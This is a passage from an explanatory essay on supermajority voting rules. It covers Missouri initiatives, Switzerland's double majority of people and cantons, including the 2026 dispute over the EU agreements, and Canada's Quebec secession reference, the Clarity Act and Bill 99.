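Missouri's legislature proposed a much stricter rule that would have required initiatives to win in every congressional district, according to *Missouri Voters Overwhelmingly Reject Measure to Cripple Future Initiatives* (Winger, 2026). If turnout were equal across the eight districts, just over half the voters in one district, or a little more than 6% of voters statewide, could have defeated a proposal that everyone else supported. Missouri's constitution had been far easier to amend. The Show-Me Institute (2019), a think tank in the state, counted more than 120 amendments since 1945, or about 1.7 a year.

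Three months later Missourians raised a different threshold by passing Amendment 6. Lawmakers need 80% of both chambers to propose changing or repealing a law or amendment that began as a citizen initiative (Kohler, 2026, *Missouri Voters Just Made It Much Harder for Lawmakers to Overturn Citizen-Led Initiatives*). The change then goes to another popular vote (Kellogg, 2026, *Missouri passes Amendment 6*). The amendment may still face a challenge in court. If it survives, it will restrict lawmakers much more than voters, who can still undo an earlier initiative with a new one by simple majority.

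New Zealand's parliament has a rule that prevents results like Florida's and Arizona's. Under its standing orders, a clause that would require a special majority for repeal must win the same majority when parliament adds it to a bill. Such a rule favors the existing simple-majority rule, since 41% of voters could block a 60% threshold. But this advantage is easier to defend than the one Florida's rule creates, because supporters of the higher threshold can try again under the same conditions. Opponents of Florida's rule could have defeated it with 50% of the vote in 2006, but now need 60% to repeal it.

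If a simple majority can abolish a 60% rule, it can do that first and then pass whatever the rule was blocking. Britain's Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011 required two-thirds of all members of the House of Commons to vote for an early election. On 28 October 2019 the government got 299 of the 434 votes it needed. The next day it introduced a short bill that set an election date regardless of the Act and needed only a simple majority. The bill passed by 438 to 20. Enough of the opposition had changed sides to meet the old threshold too, but the bill did not need to meet it. A supermajority rule that a simple majority can repeal cannot stop a determined majority, though the delay and embarrassment it causes may be useful.

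### Binding the next generation

An amendment rule strict enough to stop a determined majority today will also stop one in fifty years. Thomas Jefferson objected to binding later generations in a letter to James Madison in September 1789. Using French mortality tables, he calculated that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead within about 19 years, and he concluded that every constitution and every law should expire after that time. He rejected the reply that later generations can repeal what they dislike, because factions, corruption and unequal representation often keep a majority from getting its way.

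Madison answered Jefferson that the dead leave improvements as well as burdens, so the living owe them something. He also feared that a constitution with an expiry date would make property insecure and set off a struggle each time the date approached. Madison's view prevailed nationally, but fourteen states have adopted a milder version of Jefferson's idea. Their constitutions require a vote, usually every 10 or 20 years, on whether to call a convention to revise the document. The old constitution stays in force unless voters choose otherwise, which avoids the gap between constitutions that worried Madison.

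An unamendable clause sets the highest bar, because even a unanimous vote cannot change it. Germany's postwar drafters had reason to include one, since they had recently seen a supermajority rule fail. In March 1933 the Nazi government won the two-thirds majority that the constitution then required for amendments and passed the Enabling Act, which let it make laws without parliament. The two-thirds rule gave no protection because the government could control who voted, and it had arrested or intimidated many of the opposing deputies.

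*America's Amoral Constitution* argues that the United States takes the opposite approach and allows any rule in its Constitution to be amended. Article V forbids taking away a state's equal vote in the Senate without its consent, but nothing protects that provision from amendment. The country came close to adopting a truly unamendable clause in March 1861, when two-thirds of each house of Congress approved an amendment forbidding any later one that would let Congress abolish slavery in the states. A few states ratified it, but the Civil War cut the process short. If enough states had ratified it, the Constitution would have prohibited the Thirteenth Amendment, which ended slavery in 1865.

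Option value can support an unamendable clause that protects democracy, because voters who abolish elections take away every later choice. It does not support the slavery amendment, which would have taken a choice away from later voters to preserve one policy. Some of Germany's protected principles do not concern the ability to choose again, such as the federal structure, which later voters might reasonably want to change. Article 146 may give them a way to do so, because it lets the German people replace the whole constitution, but lawyers disagree about whether a new one could abandon the protected principles.

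## How does Switzerland's double majority work, and what does it block?

Swiss voters can change almost any part of their constitution, and they can put an amendment on the ballot by collecting 100,000 signatures. Switzerland has therefore held far more national votes under a double majority than any other country, so its record is the best evidence of what such a rule blocks.

### One ballot, counted twice

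Article 140 of the Federal Constitution requires the consent of both the people and the cantons for three kinds of proposal: constitutional amendments, accession to supranational communities or organisations for collective security, and emergency laws that have no basis in the constitution and last more than a year. These go to a vote automatically. Ordinary laws and most major treaties face only an optional referendum, which takes place if 50,000 voters or eight cantons request it within 100 days. A simple majority decides the result (Le News, *Swiss parliament split over how to put EU deals to a vote*, 2026).

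Whether a decision needs a double majority has little to do with how hard it is to undo. Voters can repeal an amendment by the same procedure that adopted it, and emergency laws expire. Only joining a body such as the European Union looks close to irreversible, though members can leave.

Each voter casts one ballot, which counts toward both the national total and the canton's result. Article 142 gives twenty cantons one vote each and six cantons half a vote each, for a total of 23. A proposal needs at least 12 of these, because it fails if the cantons tie at 11.5. Switzerland joined the United Nations in 2002 with exactly 12 cantonal votes and 54.6% of the popular vote.

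The half votes belong to cantons that split in two. Unterwalden became Obwalden and Nidwalden in the Middle Ages, religious conflict divided Appenzell in 1597, and the countryside around Basel broke away from the city in 1833. As a result, Basel-Landschaft now has half a vote for about 300,000 residents, while Uri has a full vote for about 38,000.

### A settlement after a civil war

The double majority dates from the constitution of 1848. In November 1847, the liberal, mostly Protestant cantons had defeated an alliance of seven conservative Catholic cantons in a civil war that lasted less than a month. The winners wanted a federal state, but the losers feared that a national majority would run it against them. As a compromise, the constitution created a National Council with seats based on population and a Council of States with two seats for every full canton. Amendments needed a majority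 of voters and a majority of cantons.

The drafters' text allowed revision at any time, so they did not expect amendments to be permanent. The cantonal majority was meant to protect small, Catholic and rural cantons from being outvoted, and that purpose did not depend on how long an amendment lasted.

Creating the federal state was probably the least reversible decision in modern Swiss history, but the founding vote followed a looser standard. Of the 22 cantonal votes at the time, 15.5 were for the new constitution, and the assembly of the old confederation declared it binding on all the cantons, including those that voted no. In Lucerne, officials counted people who stayed home as voting yes.

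### How much a vote weighs

Appenzell Innerrhoden, the smallest canton, has about 12,000 eligible voters and half a cantonal vote, or one vote per 24,000 voters. Zurich has about 960,000 eligible voters and one cantonal vote. A ballot in Appenzell Innerrhoden therefore weighs about 40 times as much as one in Zurich in the cantonal count, although the two weigh the same in the national count.

The imbalance has grown as the cities have grown. In the 1850 census, Zurich had about 17 times as many residents as Uri. It now has about 42 times as many, but each canton still has one vote.

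Opponents need 11.5 cantonal votes to block a proposal. They can do this with the fewest voters by winning the fourteen cantons that have the fewest voters per cantonal vote, from Appenzell Innerrhoden up to Thurgau and Basel-Stadt. Those cantons have about 18% of the country's eligible voters. If turnout is the same everywhere, bare majorities in all fourteen come to about 9% of the national vote, so in theory a proposal could fail with 91% in favour.

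That coalition is far-fetched because it needs French-speaking Neuchâtel and Jura to side with Uri and Schwyz, with whom they rarely agree. A more realistic one is the German-speaking cantons of central and eastern Switzerland plus Graubünden, Lucerne and Solothurn. It also has fourteen cantons, with 12 votes and about 27% of the electorate, and all of them voted no in both the 1992 and 2020 contests described below. If 60% of voters in each of these cantons oppose a proposal, about 16% of the country's voters are enough to stop it.

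### Ten majorities that lost

Qvortrup and Trueblood count 413 votes under the double-majority rule between 1866 and 2015. In nine of them, the proposal won the popular vote but failed because it did not win a majority of cantons. The responsible business initiative became the tenth such proposal in 2020.

| Year | Proposal | Popular vote in favour | Cantonal votes, for and against |
|---|---|---|---|
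| 1866 | Federal power over weights and measures | 50.4% | 9.5 to 12.5 |
| 1955 | Protection of tenants and consumers | 50.2% | 7 to 15 |
| 1970 | Federal finances | 55.4% | 9 to 13 |
| 1973 | Education | 52.8% | 10.5 to 11.5 |
| 1975 | Economic policy | 52.8% | 11 to 11 |
| 1983 | Energy | 50.9% | 11 to 12 |
| 1994 | Support for culture | 51.0% | 11 to 12 |
| 1994 | Easier naturalisation for young foreigners | 52.8% | 10 to 13 |
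| 2013 | Family policy | 54.3% | 10 to 13 |
| 2020 | Responsible business | 50.7% | 8.5 to 14.5 |

(There were 22 cantonal votes until Jura became a canton in 1979.)

A fixed threshold of 55% would have stopped nine of these ten proposals. It would have let the 1970 finance proposal through, but kept Switzerland out of the United Nations in 2002. UN membership had slightly less popular support than the finance proposal, but it passed because it won a majority of the cantons.

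None of the ten was irreversible. Naturalisation comes closest, because a later vote could have tightened the rules but would probably not have revoked citizenship already granted.

The 2020 initiative would have required companies based in Switzerland to respect human rights and environmental standards abroad, and made them liable in Swiss courts for harm done by firms they controlled. Zurich and Bern, the two most populous cantons, voted yes, as did most of French-speaking Switzerland. The proposal was the first citizens' initiative since 1955 to win the popular vote but lose among the cantons. A milder law, which parliament had prepared in case the initiative failed, took effect instead. It requires companies to report on their conduct and to check their supply chains for child labour and conflict minerals, but it does not include the initiative's liability rule. Supporters of the initiative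 submitted signatures for a new version in 2025.

The best-known defeat under the double majority is missing from the table because the proposal also lost the popular vote. On 6 December 1992 the Swiss rejected membership of the European Economic Area, a treaty that extends most of the European single market to countries outside the European Union. Turnout was almost 79%, and 49.7% voted yes, a loss by fewer than 24,000 votes out of about 3.5 million. The cantonal vote was 7 for and 16 against. A simple majority rule would also have rejected the treaty, but if 12,000 people had switched from no to yes, it would have won the popular vote and still been five cantonal votes short.

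### Do few failures mean a light burden?

The cantons have stopped about one in twenty of the proposals that a majority of Swiss voters supported. Ten proposals won the popular vote but failed to win a majority of cantons, while roughly 200 passed under the double majority. Those ten are only about 2% of the more than 413 votes held, but that figure understates the rule's effect, because most of the proposals that failed also lost the popular vote, as in Australia, and the cantonal majority made no difference to them.

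Of the ten proposals that the cantons have blocked, two failed in the first century or so and eight in the fifty years from 1970. Switzerland held many more votes in the later period, which explains part of the increase. The widening population gap between cantons may explain some of the rest.

Several of the defeated proposals later passed. Voters accepted a new article on economic policy in 1978, three years after the first had failed, with 68% in favour. The energy article passed after seven years with 71%, and a new education article after 33 years with 86%. In these cases the rule worked as it should under an option-value argument, delaying the changes without preventing supporters from trying again. The eventual majorities were large enough to pass any fixed threshold in ordinary use.

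The 1994 naturalisation proposal covered young foreigners who had grown up in Switzerland. In 2017, voters approved easier naturalisation with 60% of the vote and 17 cantonal votes, but only for the third generation, people with a grandparent who had already lived in the country. By then, many of the people the 1994 proposal would have helped were in their forties, and the 2017 change did not help them. Broader proposals had lost the popular vote as well as the cantonal vote in 2004, so the cantons are not the only reason the 2017 version was narrower.

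A count of failed proposals misses those that were softened beforehand to avoid defeat. The political scientist Leonhard Neidhart argued in 1970 that the threat of a referendum had turned Switzerland into a democracy of negotiation, in which governments consult every group that might defeat a law before proposing it. He was writing about referendums in general, but requiring a cantonal majority increases the number of groups that can defeat a proposal, and so the number that drafters have to satisfy. Federal officials routinely send drafts to the cantonal governments for comment.

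The effect of the cantonal majority is hard to measure because nobody records the amendments that ministers decide not to propose. In 2021 the government ended seven years of talks on an earlier agreement with the European Union without putting anything to a vote. It cited differences over wage protection, state aid and the rights of EU citizens. Ministers also knew that they might lose a referendum, and it was unclear whether one would require a cantonal majority. The rule may or may not have influenced their decision.

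However, eight of the ten failures were proposals from parliament, not citizens. Parliament had the chance to soften them and still misjudged the cantons, so softening in advance is at best incomplete. The need for a majority of cantons mainly affects proposals with between 50% and 55% support; for a proposal that starts at 70%, the distribution of support across cantons doesn't matter.

### The dispute over the EU agreements

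After the 1992 defeat, Switzerland negotiated separate agreements with the European Union on individual subjects. Voters approved the first package in an optional referendum in 2000, with 67.2% in favour. Parliament is now debating a third package. Its core, a "stabilisation" part, would update existing agreements on air and land transport, trade in food, the mutual recognition of product tests and the free movement of people (La Télé, *Accords Suisse-UE*, 2026). This part would also create a standing procedure for adopting new EU law in these fields, and an arbitration tribunal that would rely on the EU's Court of Justice to interpret that law.

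Nobody disputes that the people should be able to vote on it. The two sides disagree about whether the cantons should count.

The case for a simple majority starts with Article 140, which requires a double majority for joining a supranational community or an organisation for collective security. The agreements, though important, do not make Switzerland a member of either. Article 141 assigns treaties with important legislative content to the optional referendum, which is how the first package went to a vote. In 2012, three-quarters of voters rejected a proposal to require a double majority for a wider range of treaties.

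Supporters of a double majority have two legal routes. One is a mandatory referendum "sui generis" (in a class of its own). On this view, parliament can add a treaty to the Article 140 list if the treaty is as weighty as a constitutional amendment. Parliament did so in 1920 for League of Nations membership, which passed by a single cantonal vote, and in 1992 for the European Economic Area. A minority of the National Council's foreign-affairs committee argues that the new agreements gravely affect Switzerland's internal structure, according to La Télé's *Accords avec l'UE* (2026).

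The other route is to write the agreements into the constitution. Under Article 121a, which voters added in 2014, Switzerland manages immigration autonomously and may not conclude new treaties that conflict with this. The agreements would extend free movement. La Télé's *Accords Suisse-UE* (2026), an earlier report from 30 June, describes a draft clause that would permit approval of the agreements despite the immigration article. As a constitutional amendment, the clause would automatically need both majorities. A committee of the Council of States adopted it by 7 votes to 6 and kept the "sui generis" referendum in reserve.

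The second route has the firmer legal basis if the treaty does contradict the constitution, because amending the constitution is the regular way to resolve such a conflict. The Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government, rejected the draft on 12 August, according to La Télé's *Accords UE* (2026). It argued that the package already complies with the constitution and that the proposed procedure departs from the one the constitution lays down. It also warned that the draft would set a precedent for future treaties.

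Article 190 obliges Swiss courts to apply federal laws and international law even where these may conflict with the constitution. Parliament therefore has the last word on which majority the constitution requires, and it decides this by simple majority.

The Council of States, which represents the cantons, took up the package in September. It backed the package in principle by 29 votes to 15, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss Senate gives clear backing to EU treaty package* (2026), and finished on 1 October after some 24 hours of debate. It also decided that approval should require a majority of cantons as well as of voters. Blunschi (2026), in *Ständerat bleibt bei Bilateralen III auf Kurs*, treats this decision as one of the few departures from the government's course. Many of the members who voted for the requirement had also supported the agreements.

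Two National Council committees then reached opposite conclusions. On 16 November, the committee on political institutions discussed four variants and voted 14 to 11 for a double majority on the stabilisation part, according to Südostschweiz's *Kommission verlangt Volks- und Ständemehr für die EU-Verträge*. On 18 November, the foreign-affairs committee, which leads on the package, voted 15 to 10 for an optional referendum. It also voted 16 to 8, with one abstention, against writing the package into the constitution, according to Le News.

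The full chamber has not decided yet. Its six-day debate begins on 7 December 2026, according to RFJ's *Le National empoigne à son tour le paquet d'accords avec l'UE* (2026). If it sides with the foreign-affairs committee, the question returns to the Council of States. Each chamber can consider a disputed point up to three times before a joint committee proposes a compromise. If either chamber rejects the compromise, the bill fails.

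### Where 58% comes from

Requiring a cantonal majority would make the agreements significantly harder to approve (Rigendinger, 2026, *Cantonal majority*). According to new calculations reported in *Neue Zahlen zu den Bilateralen III* (Kleinschmidt, 2026), they would need close to 58% of the popular vote, because with less than that a majority of the cantons would be in doubt.

One way to derive such a figure is to take an earlier vote, rank the cantons by how favourable they were, and count down the list to the canton that supplies the twelfth cantonal vote. If support there was eight points below the national level, national support has to reach 58% before the canton reaches 50%. The method assumes that support rises or falls by the same amount in every canton.

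The national share of the vote that the pro-European side would need to win a majority of cantons depends heavily on which earlier vote serves as the model. In 1992 the twelfth cantonal vote would have come from Aargau, where about 40% supported joining the European Economic Area, ten points less than nationally. That implies a requirement of about 60%, though the true figure was probably a little lower, since Geneva, Vaud and Neuchâtel were already near 80% and had less room to rise. In the 2014 immigration vote, 49.7% opposed the new article nationally, and the opponents' twelfth cantonal vote would have come from Lucerne, where about 47% opposed it. That implies a requirement of only about 53%.

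An estimate of 58% is therefore closer to the divided Switzerland of 1992 than to the Switzerland of 2014. The cantons have never blocked a proposal that won more than 55.4% of the popular vote, so 58% would be unprecedented. The estimate could still be right, because votes on Europe have split the cantons more sharply than votes on most subjects, but it is best read as the middle of a wide range.

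The range matters because public support may well end up inside it. Blick's *Accords avec l'UE* (2026) reports that a poll published on 1 December found the Swiss leaning towards the agreements but still very undecided. If support settles at 55%, parliament's choice between the two kinds of referendum will in effect decide the result.

### Would the cantons be protecting an option?

In 2026, the two sides argued about the wording of the constitution, the importance of the agreements and the precedent that a double majority would set. Neither side based its case on how hard the agreements would be to undo. Supporters of a double majority came closest to that argument when they objected to the institutional rules, because a procedure for adopting future EU law commits Switzerland to more than the text being voted on.

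The agreements are legally reversible. Switzerland can end the existing agreement on free movement with six months' notice, though 61.7% of voters rejected doing so in September 2020. Parliament and voters could also refuse to adopt particular new EU laws, but the European Union could then take countermeasures, and the arbitrators would judge whether these were proportionate. The foreign-affairs committee wants to strengthen the role of parliament and the cantons in this procedure, as Südostschweiz's *Federführende Nationalratskommission gegen Ständemehr beim EU-Paket* reports.

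In practice, leaving would be disruptive. Ending free movement would also end the other agreements in the first package, and Switzerland would need the European Union's consent to restore them. By then, companies and families would have arranged their affairs around the agreements. Opponents of the European Economic Area treaty made a similar point in 1992. The treaty allowed withdrawal with twelve months' notice, but the government had applied for full EU membership that May, so they could plausibly present the treaty as the first step in an irreversible process.

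A no vote also has lasting effects. After the no in 1992, almost ten years passed before the first package of agreements came into force. Since 2021 the European Union has declined to update the agreement on recognising product tests for medical devices, so Swiss manufacturers have lost their easy access to its market. Other parts of the arrangement could go out of date in the same way. This gradual decline of the status quo weakens the argument from option value but doesn't remove it.

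A double majority would probably make joining the agreements harder than leaving them. Approval would take about 58% of the popular vote. A citizens' initiative to end the agreements would also need both majorities, but the cantons lean towards leaving, so the main hurdle would be winning a majority of the popular vote. The 2014 immigration article passed with 50.3% of voters and 14.5 cantonal votes. The value of keeping options open could justify such a gap if entering the agreements were much harder to reverse than staying out. The past thirty years suggest that both can be reversed, slowly and with some losses, so the case for a gap of eight points is weak. Supporters of the double majority have a better argument, which persuaded people in 1848: small cantons should not have to accept a change in how the country governs itself merely because the large ones want it.

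The Swiss constitution lets voters demand a referendum on an irreversible treaty, but irreversibility alone does not trigger the double majority. Voters gained this right in 1921 for treaties that would last indefinitely or for more than fifteen years. Article 141 now grants it for treaties of unlimited duration that Switzerland cannot terminate, along with several other kinds. If 50,000 people demanded a vote on a treaty that the country could never leave, a simple majority of voters could approve it, while a new constitutional article on support for culture would also need 12 cantonal votes.

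## What is a "clear majority" for secession in Canada?

If a Canadian province votes to secede, the federal House of Commons decides after the count whether the majority was clear enough, and the federal government may negotiate only if it was. Swiss politicians, by contrast, have argued for months about which majority the EU agreements need, but they will settle the question before anyone votes.

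### A margin of 54,288 votes

Canada adopted this system after a very close vote in Quebec, its mainly French-speaking province. On 30 October 1995, Quebecers voted on whether the province should offer the rest of Canada a new economic and political partnership and then become sovereign. EFA (2021), a European party of regionalist and pro-independence movements, gives the result as 50.58% no and 49.42% yes, on a turnout of 93.52%. The two sides were 54,288 votes apart out of about 4.67 million, so yes would have won if 27,145 no voters had switched. Officials rejected about 86,000 more ballots as invalid, which exceeded the margin.

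The yes campaign accepted its defeat, but there was no agreement on what would happen after an equally narrow yes. Quebec's law set no threshold higher than half of the valid votes. The federal government had not promised to accept such a result, and Canada's constitution contained no rule on secession. Quebec's premier, Jacques Parizeau, had introduced a bill that would have let the provincial legislature proclaim independence without following Canada's procedure for amending the constitution.

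Turnout was so high that even a bare yes majority would have been about 46% of the electorate, enough to meet Denmark's 40% approval quorum. The argument would have been about whether half the votes should be enough to break up a country, not about low turnout.

A supermajority rule would have answered that question, but it might not have guaranteed lasting support. After the Meech Lake Accord failed in 1990, polls put support for sovereignty at nearly two-thirds, according to EFA. The next year Quebec's legislature scheduled a sovereignty referendum for 1992, though Quebecers voted that year on a different constitutional package instead. If the sovereignty vote had taken place at the height of anger over Meech Lake, yes might have passed a 60% threshold with support that had disappeared by 1995. Polls are weaker evidence than a vote, since people can use them to complain without risk, but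 a fall of about 15 points in five years is large.

### What the Supreme Court decided

In September 1996 the federal government asked the Supreme Court of Canada whether Quebec could secede unilaterally, meaning without first negotiating with the other provinces and the federal government. Quebec's government refused to take part, so the court appointed a lawyer to argue the other side. All nine judges joined a single opinion, *Reference re Secession of Quebec* (1998).

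The judges found that Quebec had no right to secede unilaterally. Secession would change how Canadian territory is governed, so it legally requires a constitutional amendment (paragraph 84), which must be negotiated. International law gave Quebec no unilateral right either. It gives a right to secede to colonies, to peoples under foreign domination and possibly to groups shut out of their own government, and the judges found that Quebecers were none of these.

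The judges also held that the rest of Canada could not ignore a yes vote. In paragraph 87 they wrote that a referendum has no direct legal effect but deserves considerable weight as an expression of what people want. Any member of the federation may propose a constitutional change, and the others have a duty to discuss it. Paragraph 88 applies this duty to secession, so the federal government and the other provinces must negotiate if the people of a province clearly reject the existing constitutional order.

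The federal government and the other provinces do not have to agree to secession. The Supreme Court held that Quebec could not dictate the terms, because talks with a guaranteed outcome would not be negotiations (paragraph 91), but that the other governments could not carry on as if nothing had happened (paragraph 92). The judges accepted that good-faith talks might still fail, and they declined to speculate about what would follow (paragraph 97).

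The duty to negotiate arises only after "a clear majority on a clear question". The judges called this a "qualitative evaluation" and gave no percentage, but said the result must be free of ambiguity in both the question and the support it achieves. They wrote in paragraphs 100 and 101 that only political actors have the information to decide when the ambiguity has gone, and that courts have no supervisory role in that decision.

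Canadians disagree about what "clear majority" means. Most politicians in Quebec think it means 50% plus one vote, according to *The Quebec Secession Reference and the federal Clarity Act* (Mathieu and Guénette, 2023). On this view, "clear" rules out fraud and confusing questions but does not raise the threshold. Others, including Stéphane Dion, the federal minister responsible for the Clarity Act, want a considerably larger majority.

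The opinion partly supports Dion's side. A majority of one vote in an electorate of millions, with thousands of ballots disputed, is hard to call free of ambiguity. In paragraph 76 the judges also denied that Canadians had ever accepted a system of simple majority rule. The next paragraph refers to an "enhanced majority", but it is about amending the constitution. Secession would have to meet that requirement at a later stage, so the passage does not show that the referendum needs a supermajority as well.

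A province that wins a referendum must still negotiate a constitutional amendment to leave Canada lawfully. Paragraph 93 of the Secession Reference describes negotiations between representatives of two majorities, one in Quebec and one in Canada as a whole, neither of which overrides the other. This resembles a double majority, although the court did not require a vote in the rest of the country. The court also did not decide whether seven provinces or all ten would have to approve the amendment.

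### Did the judges rely on irreversibility?

The judges' main reasons for putting a constitution beyond the reach of a simple majority are that this can protect individual rights, protect vulnerable minorities, and stop one level of government from taking power from another (paragraphs 73 and 74). All three would also apply to a change that voters could reverse the following year, so they do not depend on whether secession can be undone.

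Quebec illustrates the second and third grounds. French speakers are a minority in Canada but a majority in Quebec, and federalism gives them their own government. Secession would create new minorities, including the province's English speakers, and would affect Indigenous peoples who occupy much of its northern land. A large yes vote would not settle what happens to these groups. The judges required negotiation as well as a clear majority because, they stressed, even a very strong majority could not set aside minority rights or democracy in the other provinces.

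The court comes closest to arguing from irreversibility in its account of Nova Scotia. The province joined Canada in 1867, and in elections that September, opponents of the union won 18 of its 19 federal seats and 36 of the 38 seats in its legislature. Britain refused to let the province leave. The Colonial Secretary replied that New Brunswick had joined in reliance on Nova Scotia's membership, and that people had already taken on large political and commercial obligations. The judges added that such ties had multiplied immeasurably since then, and warned in paragraph 149 that a vote to secede would put them at risk.

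This argument concerns how hard it is to leave, whereas option value depends on how hard it would be to return. Leaving might be hard and returning easy, or the reverse. In Canada, returning would probably be difficult, since a former province would need the consent of the country it had left. That gives some support to an argument from option value, but the judges did not develop it.

The judges' concern for existing ties also raises the problem of joining and leaving under different rules. Newfoundland chose to enter Canada in 1948 with 52.3% of the vote, which would not be enough to leave under a 60% threshold. The judges would presumably answer that decades of shared institutions have changed what is at stake, as just one year had in Nova Scotia.

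The duty to negotiate also weakens the case for a high threshold at the referendum. If a yes vote only opens talks, voters can still change their minds when they see the terms. Option value is therefore a stronger reason for a demanding test at the final step than at the first. But the court did not require a second referendum on the terms. It also acknowledged in paragraph 155 that a province might secede unlawfully and win recognition from other countries. A government that thinks the first yes vote authorises it to declare independence if talks fail could do so without holding another vote.

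### The Clarity Act

The federal parliament responded with *An Act to give effect to the requirement for clarity* (Government of Canada, 2000), usually called the Clarity Act. It applies to every province and requires the House of Commons to judge whether the question is clear before a referendum and whether the majority is clear afterwards.

Once a province publishes its question, the House of Commons has 30 days to decide whether it is clear, plus another 40 if a federal election is held during that time. The question must produce a clear answer on whether the province should leave Canada and become an independent state. It cannot merely ask for a mandate to negotiate, or obscure the choice by mentioning other possibilities, such as a partnership with Canada. The questions in Quebec's two sovereignty referendums would probably have failed this test. In 1980 the Quebec government asked for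 a mandate to negotiate a new arrangement with Canada, and in 1995 it combined sovereignty with an offer of partnership.

If the question is clear and the province seeks negotiations after the vote, the House decides whether a clear majority of the population wants to leave. It must consider three things:

- the size of the majority among valid votes;
- the percentage of eligible voters who took part;
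- any other matters or circumstances that it considers relevant.

At both stages, the House must also consider the views of the parties in the province's legislature, the other provinces and territories, the Senate and the representatives of Indigenous peoples. An earlier version, the Privy Council Office's *Draft Bill to give effect to the requirement for clarity*, did not mention Indigenous representatives at these stages. If the House finds the question or the majority unclear, the federal government must not negotiate.

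Notes beside each clause of the draft list the paragraphs of the court's opinion that the government thought most relevant. They show how much Parliament added to the opinion. For the three factors, the notes cite only paragraph 87, which does not mention turnout or allow the House to consider anything it thinks relevant. For the special role of the House of Commons, they cite paragraphs in which the judges leave the decision to "political actors" and elected representatives, without giving any one legislature the final say.

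Parliament also came closer than the judges to arguing from permanence. The preamble calls the break-up of a democratic state a matter of the utmost gravity and warns that secession could end people's Canadian citizenship. None of the paragraphs cited for that warning mentions citizenship. Losing citizenship could be irreversible for an individual, in Pols and Romijn's sense, even if the province later rejoined Canada, so it is a better reason for caution than the seriousness of the subject alone. But the Act does not use this risk to set a required percentage.

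Two features of the procedure make its outcome harder to predict. The House's 30-day limit applies only to its review of the question, so it could take months to judge the majority while markets, citizens and foreign governments waited. The House also decides by ordinary resolution, which needs only a simple majority of the members voting, so a bare majority of MPs could rule that a much larger majority in Quebec was not clear.

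A simple majority in Parliament can also repeal the Act. Christine Normandin of the Bloc Québécois, a pro-independence party, introduced a one-page bill to do this in the House of Commons of Canada on 2 June, *An Act to repeal the Clarity Act* (2026). Repeal would not end the constitutional duty to negotiate or the disagreement about what majority creates it.

### Quebec's reply: 50% plus one

Quebec's legislature passed its own law in December 2000, usually called Bill 99. It declares that the Quebec people alone may decide how to choose their political status, and that no other parliament may constrain their democratic will. It also sets the winning threshold at 50% of the valid votes plus one.

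Keith Henderson, a former leader of the Equality Party, which defended the rights of English speakers in Quebec, spent two decades trying to have Bill 99 struck down. The Superior Court of Quebec upheld the law in 2018. The Government of Canada welcomed the ruling in its *Statement regarding the judgement of the Superior Court of Quebec* (2018) because the judge had found that the law gave Quebec no right to secede unilaterally.

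Henderson argued on appeal that Quebec could leave only through the constitution's amendment formulas, and that every province would have a veto. The Court of Appeal rejected his argument in April 2021, in a judgment that EFA reprints in English. The judges pointed out that the Supreme Court had deliberately avoided choosing a formula. Their point also undercuts the federal statement of 2018, which presented amendment under those formulas as one of the Supreme Court's findings.

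By then the federal government was no longer asking the court to strike down the law. It accepted that the provisions were valid if they concerned only Quebec's internal affairs, but wanted the court to declare that they could never justify unilateral secession. It also wanted a declaration that Quebec is a province of Canada. The judges refused both requests. They reasoned that the Supreme Court had already dealt with unilateral secession, and that declaring Quebec a province would serve no legal purpose and would inflame feelings.

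The appeal court did make one change, striking out the paragraph in which the trial judge declared that Bill 99 respected the Canadian constitution. The appeal judges thought Quebec had passed the law at least partly to prepare for a unilateral declaration of independence. If Quebec ever used it that way, a future court would have to decide the case on its facts, without treating the 2021 ruling as a precedent. CTV News' *Both sides declare a win after appeal ruling on Bill 99* reports that Henderson called this a major victory, while supporters of Bill 99 celebrated because the law stayed in force.

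Both could claim success because Bill 99 determines which option wins a referendum in Quebec, while the Clarity Act governs whether the federal government may negotiate afterwards. After a 51% yes vote, Quebec's government could declare that independence had won and the House of Commons could find that there was no clear majority, each following its own law. The appeal judges repeated that what counts as a clear majority is primarily, and perhaps exclusively, a political question. They upheld 50% plus one as part of Quebec's law without deciding whether it would oblige anyone else to negotiate.

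### A number before the vote or a judgment after it?

Whoever judges a majority after the vote can consider factors that a single percentage leaves out. This example compares how four possible results of a provincial independence referendum would be judged under Bill 99's rule, a fixed 55% threshold and the Clarity Act.

| Yes share | Turnout | Yes voters as a share of the electorate | 50% plus one | Fixed 55% | Clarity Act |
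|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50.5% | 94% | 47.5% | Passes | Fails | The Commons decides |
| 54% | 94% | 50.8% | Passes | Fails | The Commons decides |
| 56% | 60% | 33.6% | Passes | Passes | The Commons decides |
| 62% | 90% | 55.8% | Passes | Passes | The Commons decides |

Under a 55% threshold, a 56% result backed by a third of the electorate would pass, while a 54% result backed by more than half of it would fail. The House of Commons could avoid this by considering turnout. It could also consider a boycott, intimidation, or a false claim that changed many votes at the last minute.

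But a rule written in advance could provide most of this flexibility. An approval quorum would deal with low turnout. Election officials and courts already investigate fraud, and can order a new vote if it affected the result. Only cases nobody foresaw need an open-ended judgment, and they do not justify leaving the ordinary case of a clean vote with high turnout undecided.

Mathieu and Guénette defend leaving the question open for a different reason. They borrow the political scientist Michael Foley's idea of a "constitutional abeyance", a gap that people deliberately leave unfilled because each side can interpret it in its own way. A federation of more than one nation may last longer if nobody forces its members to agree on what it is. In their view, Parliament should have left the court's opinion alone until real negotiations made a decision necessary.

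Mathieu and Guénette can consistently value ambiguity and object that the Clarity Act leaves the crucial percentage undefined, if ambiguity is valuable only while neither side controls how to resolve it. Under the Act, the federal parliament has that control. It is both a party to the dispute and its judge, and it can adjust its idea of clarity to suit its political aims. Mathieu and Guénette object less to parliament's review of the question, because that takes place before the vote, when the province can still change the wording.

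Ambiguity also becomes a problem once people have to act on a result. While support for independence is at 35%, federalists and separatists can disagree about what a clear majority is without having to settle the question. If 53% voted yes, the federal government would have to either agree to negotiate or refuse. If it refused, half the province might quickly come to think that Ottawa had cancelled its vote.

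Qvortrup and Trueblood argue that disagreement about the threshold itself undermines trust in referendums altogether, and they use the debates over the Clarity Act as their example. They consider this worse than a majority missing a known threshold. That happened in British Columbia in 2005, when 57% of voters backed a new electoral system but the law had set the threshold at 60% before the vote.

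A rough calculation suggests that such disagreement would be likely. Suppose polls show an even split, the yes vote follows a bell curve around 50% with a standard deviation of 4 points, and Quebec considers 50% plus one sufficient while the Commons would privately insist on 55%. The yes vote then has a 39% chance of falling between the two thresholds and an 11% chance of exceeding 55%, so almost four out of five yes victories would end in a dispute. If the Commons would insist on 60%, nearly all of them would.

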